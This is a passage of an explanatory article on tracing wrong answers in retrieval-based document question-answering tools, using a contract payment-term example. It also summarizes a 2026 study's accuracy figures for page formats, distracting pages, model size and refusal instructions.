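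If authors overlook false details about their own papers, someone checking a contract written by a supplier's lawyer will probably overlook more. A short checklist for contracts could include whether each cited clause exists, belongs to the right supplier and is changed by any later document.

The scientists also found it hard to tell why an answer was wrong. The system once replied that a paper did not give specific numerical results, although they were in a table on page 8. The reply would have been the same whether the document reader failed to extract the table, the search missed it, or the model failed to recognize it as the answer.

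The system was much weaker than a current commercial tool. It used an older open model, which received around 60 sentences at a time, so the study is a better guide to what people notice than to how often tools fail.

### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose a tool wrongly answers the payment question with "30 days" and cites the packaging contract. To find the cause, a developer first writes down the right answer, 45 days, and the sentence that supports it, which is in the letter that changed the term. The developer then traces that sentence through the tool.

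| Step | Check | Result in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Does the text extracted from the letter contain the sentence? | Yes |
| Indexing | Is the sentence whole in one passage, with a label naming the contract? | It is whole but has no label |
| Retrieval | Is the passage among the first 100 candidates? | Yes, in 38th place |
| Selection | Is it among the 20 passages the model received? | No, the reranker put it 27th |

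The order matters because a failure at one step makes all the later checks fail too. If the letter were a scan with no extracted text, adjusting the reranker would not help. The developer should run the retrieval check with the tool's rewritten version of the question, since the tool searched with that version.

Selection looks like the cause, but the developer still has to test whether the model would have used the letter. To do this, the developer can replace the 20th passage in the context with the letter's passage by hand and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the model still answers "30 days" in seven of ten attempts. The letter refers only to "our agreement", and nothing in the passage shows that this means the packaging contract.

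The developer now adds the label "Amendment to the packaging contract", and the model answers "45 days" all ten times. So the tool had two faults, and raising the limit from 20 passages to 30 would have fixed only one. The label might fix both, since it could also help the search. To test this, the developer adds the label to the index and runs the original question through the whole tool again.

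If the model had still answered "30 days" with the label in place, the next test would be to give it only the clause and the letter. A correct answer would suggest that the other 18 passages had distracted it, while a wrong one would suggest a fault in the model or its instructions. An error like the one Lexis+ AI made when it cited *People v. Lopez* for the rule that case had overturned would also suggest such a fault.

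The repeated attempts are necessary because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it would have answered "45 days" 30% of the time without the change, one right answer is weak evidence that the change helped. Five right answers in a row would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵).

Someone who can't inspect the tool has fewer ways to trace an error. *MedDiscover*, a study of a tool for medical papers, could not fully score NotebookLM's search or the faithfulness of its answers because NotebookLM did not show the text it had retrieved. The legal tools showed which documents they had retrieved but not which parts the model received.

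A user can still narrow down the cause by changing which files are selected. If the tool can't quote the payment sentence when only the letter is selected, it probably failed to read the letter. If it answers "45 days" with the letter and the packaging contract selected but "30 days" with all thirteen files, the likely cause is either a failed search or distraction by the other contracts. This test can't separate the two, because selecting fewer files both makes the search easier and removes distractors.

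A developer who has collected many wrong answers can count how many of them each correction fixes. Suppose the selected passages lacked the evidence for 30 of 50 wrong answers, and adding it by hand corrects 21 of those 30. The search contributed to 30 errors, but a perfect search would remove only 21, because the other nine have a second fault that appears only once the evidence is added.

### How often the right pages are enough

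*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) applied this kind of test to 1,091 questions about 135 documents. The documents averaged 48 pages, about the length of one of the contracts, and many contained tables and charts. People had already marked the pages that held the evidence, so the researchers could supply the right pages and change one thing at a time. Most of the tests used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes text and images.

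The researchers first examined how the tool reads a page. The table shows the share of answerable questions the model got right when given exactly the right pages.

| Form of the pages | All questions | Questions about charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text stored in the PDF | 31.9% | 18.5% |
| Text from a program that converts page images | 38.8% | 19.1% |
| Images only | 45.6% | 43.3% |
| Converted text and images | 52.5% | 45.5% |

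Even with the right pages in the best of these forms, the model got 47.5% of the questions wrong, and better search could not have corrected those answers. The error rate depends on the documents, since the same model scored 71.9% on a second set of questions.

The form in which the model received each page mattered most for scans, which usually have no text stored in the PDF. With only the stored text, the model answered 4.0% of the questions about scanned documents correctly. Adding page images raised this to 57.7%. If the packaging letter were a scan, giving the model an image of it could help more than any change to the search.

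To test selection, the researchers took questions that needed several pages and removed one of those pages. Accuracy fell from 39.2% to 18.5% without the page the search ranked lowest, and to 15.9% without the one it ranked highest. In one example, a sentence named a method at the bottom of one page and said what it did on the next. Given only the first page, the model answered with a different method, named in a nearby heading, instead of refusing to answer.

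They then kept all the right pages and added others. Adding 18 pages lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 43.2%, and more than half of that drop came with the first three. Many more answers changed than the net drop shows. In a closer comparison, adding the three most similar pages turned 13.3% of the answers from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right.

One question was about the residential capacity of Staten Island. The model misread the table when it received only the correct page, read it correctly with three more pages, misread it again with 13 and read it correctly with 18. A change that fixes the answer to the payment question could likewise break the answer to the notice question, so a developer should rerun a whole set of questions after every fix.

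Larger models made better use of the right pages but still had trouble combining facts. Accuracy on questions with one source of evidence rose from 51.0% with the smallest version of Qwen3-VL to 74.4% with the largest tested. On questions that needed several sources, it rose from 29.0% to 49.9%. One question required adding two numbers from different pages to get a measure of Costco's profit. The two smallest models gave only the first number, the third added items that didn't belong, and the largest got it right.

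The researchers also tested whether instructions could prevent unsupported answers. For questions the document didn't answer, they gave the model the three pages that a keyword search ranked highest.

| Instruction to Qwen3-VL-8B | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% | 6.2% | 52.5% |
| Refuse if the evidence is missing | 74.6% | 27.7% | 41.4% |
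| The same, but reason step by step first | 85.5% | 19.9% | 53.0% |

Having the model reason first restored the accuracy lost with the plain instruction and led it to refuse more of the unanswerable questions. With Gemma 3 12B, however, the same addition barely improved accuracy and slightly reduced correct refusals. Developers therefore need to retest an instruction when they switch models.

The study used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and let them search only once. When given the right pages, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length answered 62.2% of the questions correctly, so the strongest current models would probably make fewer errors at this last step. A larger share of their errors may then come from reading the files and selecting the pages.
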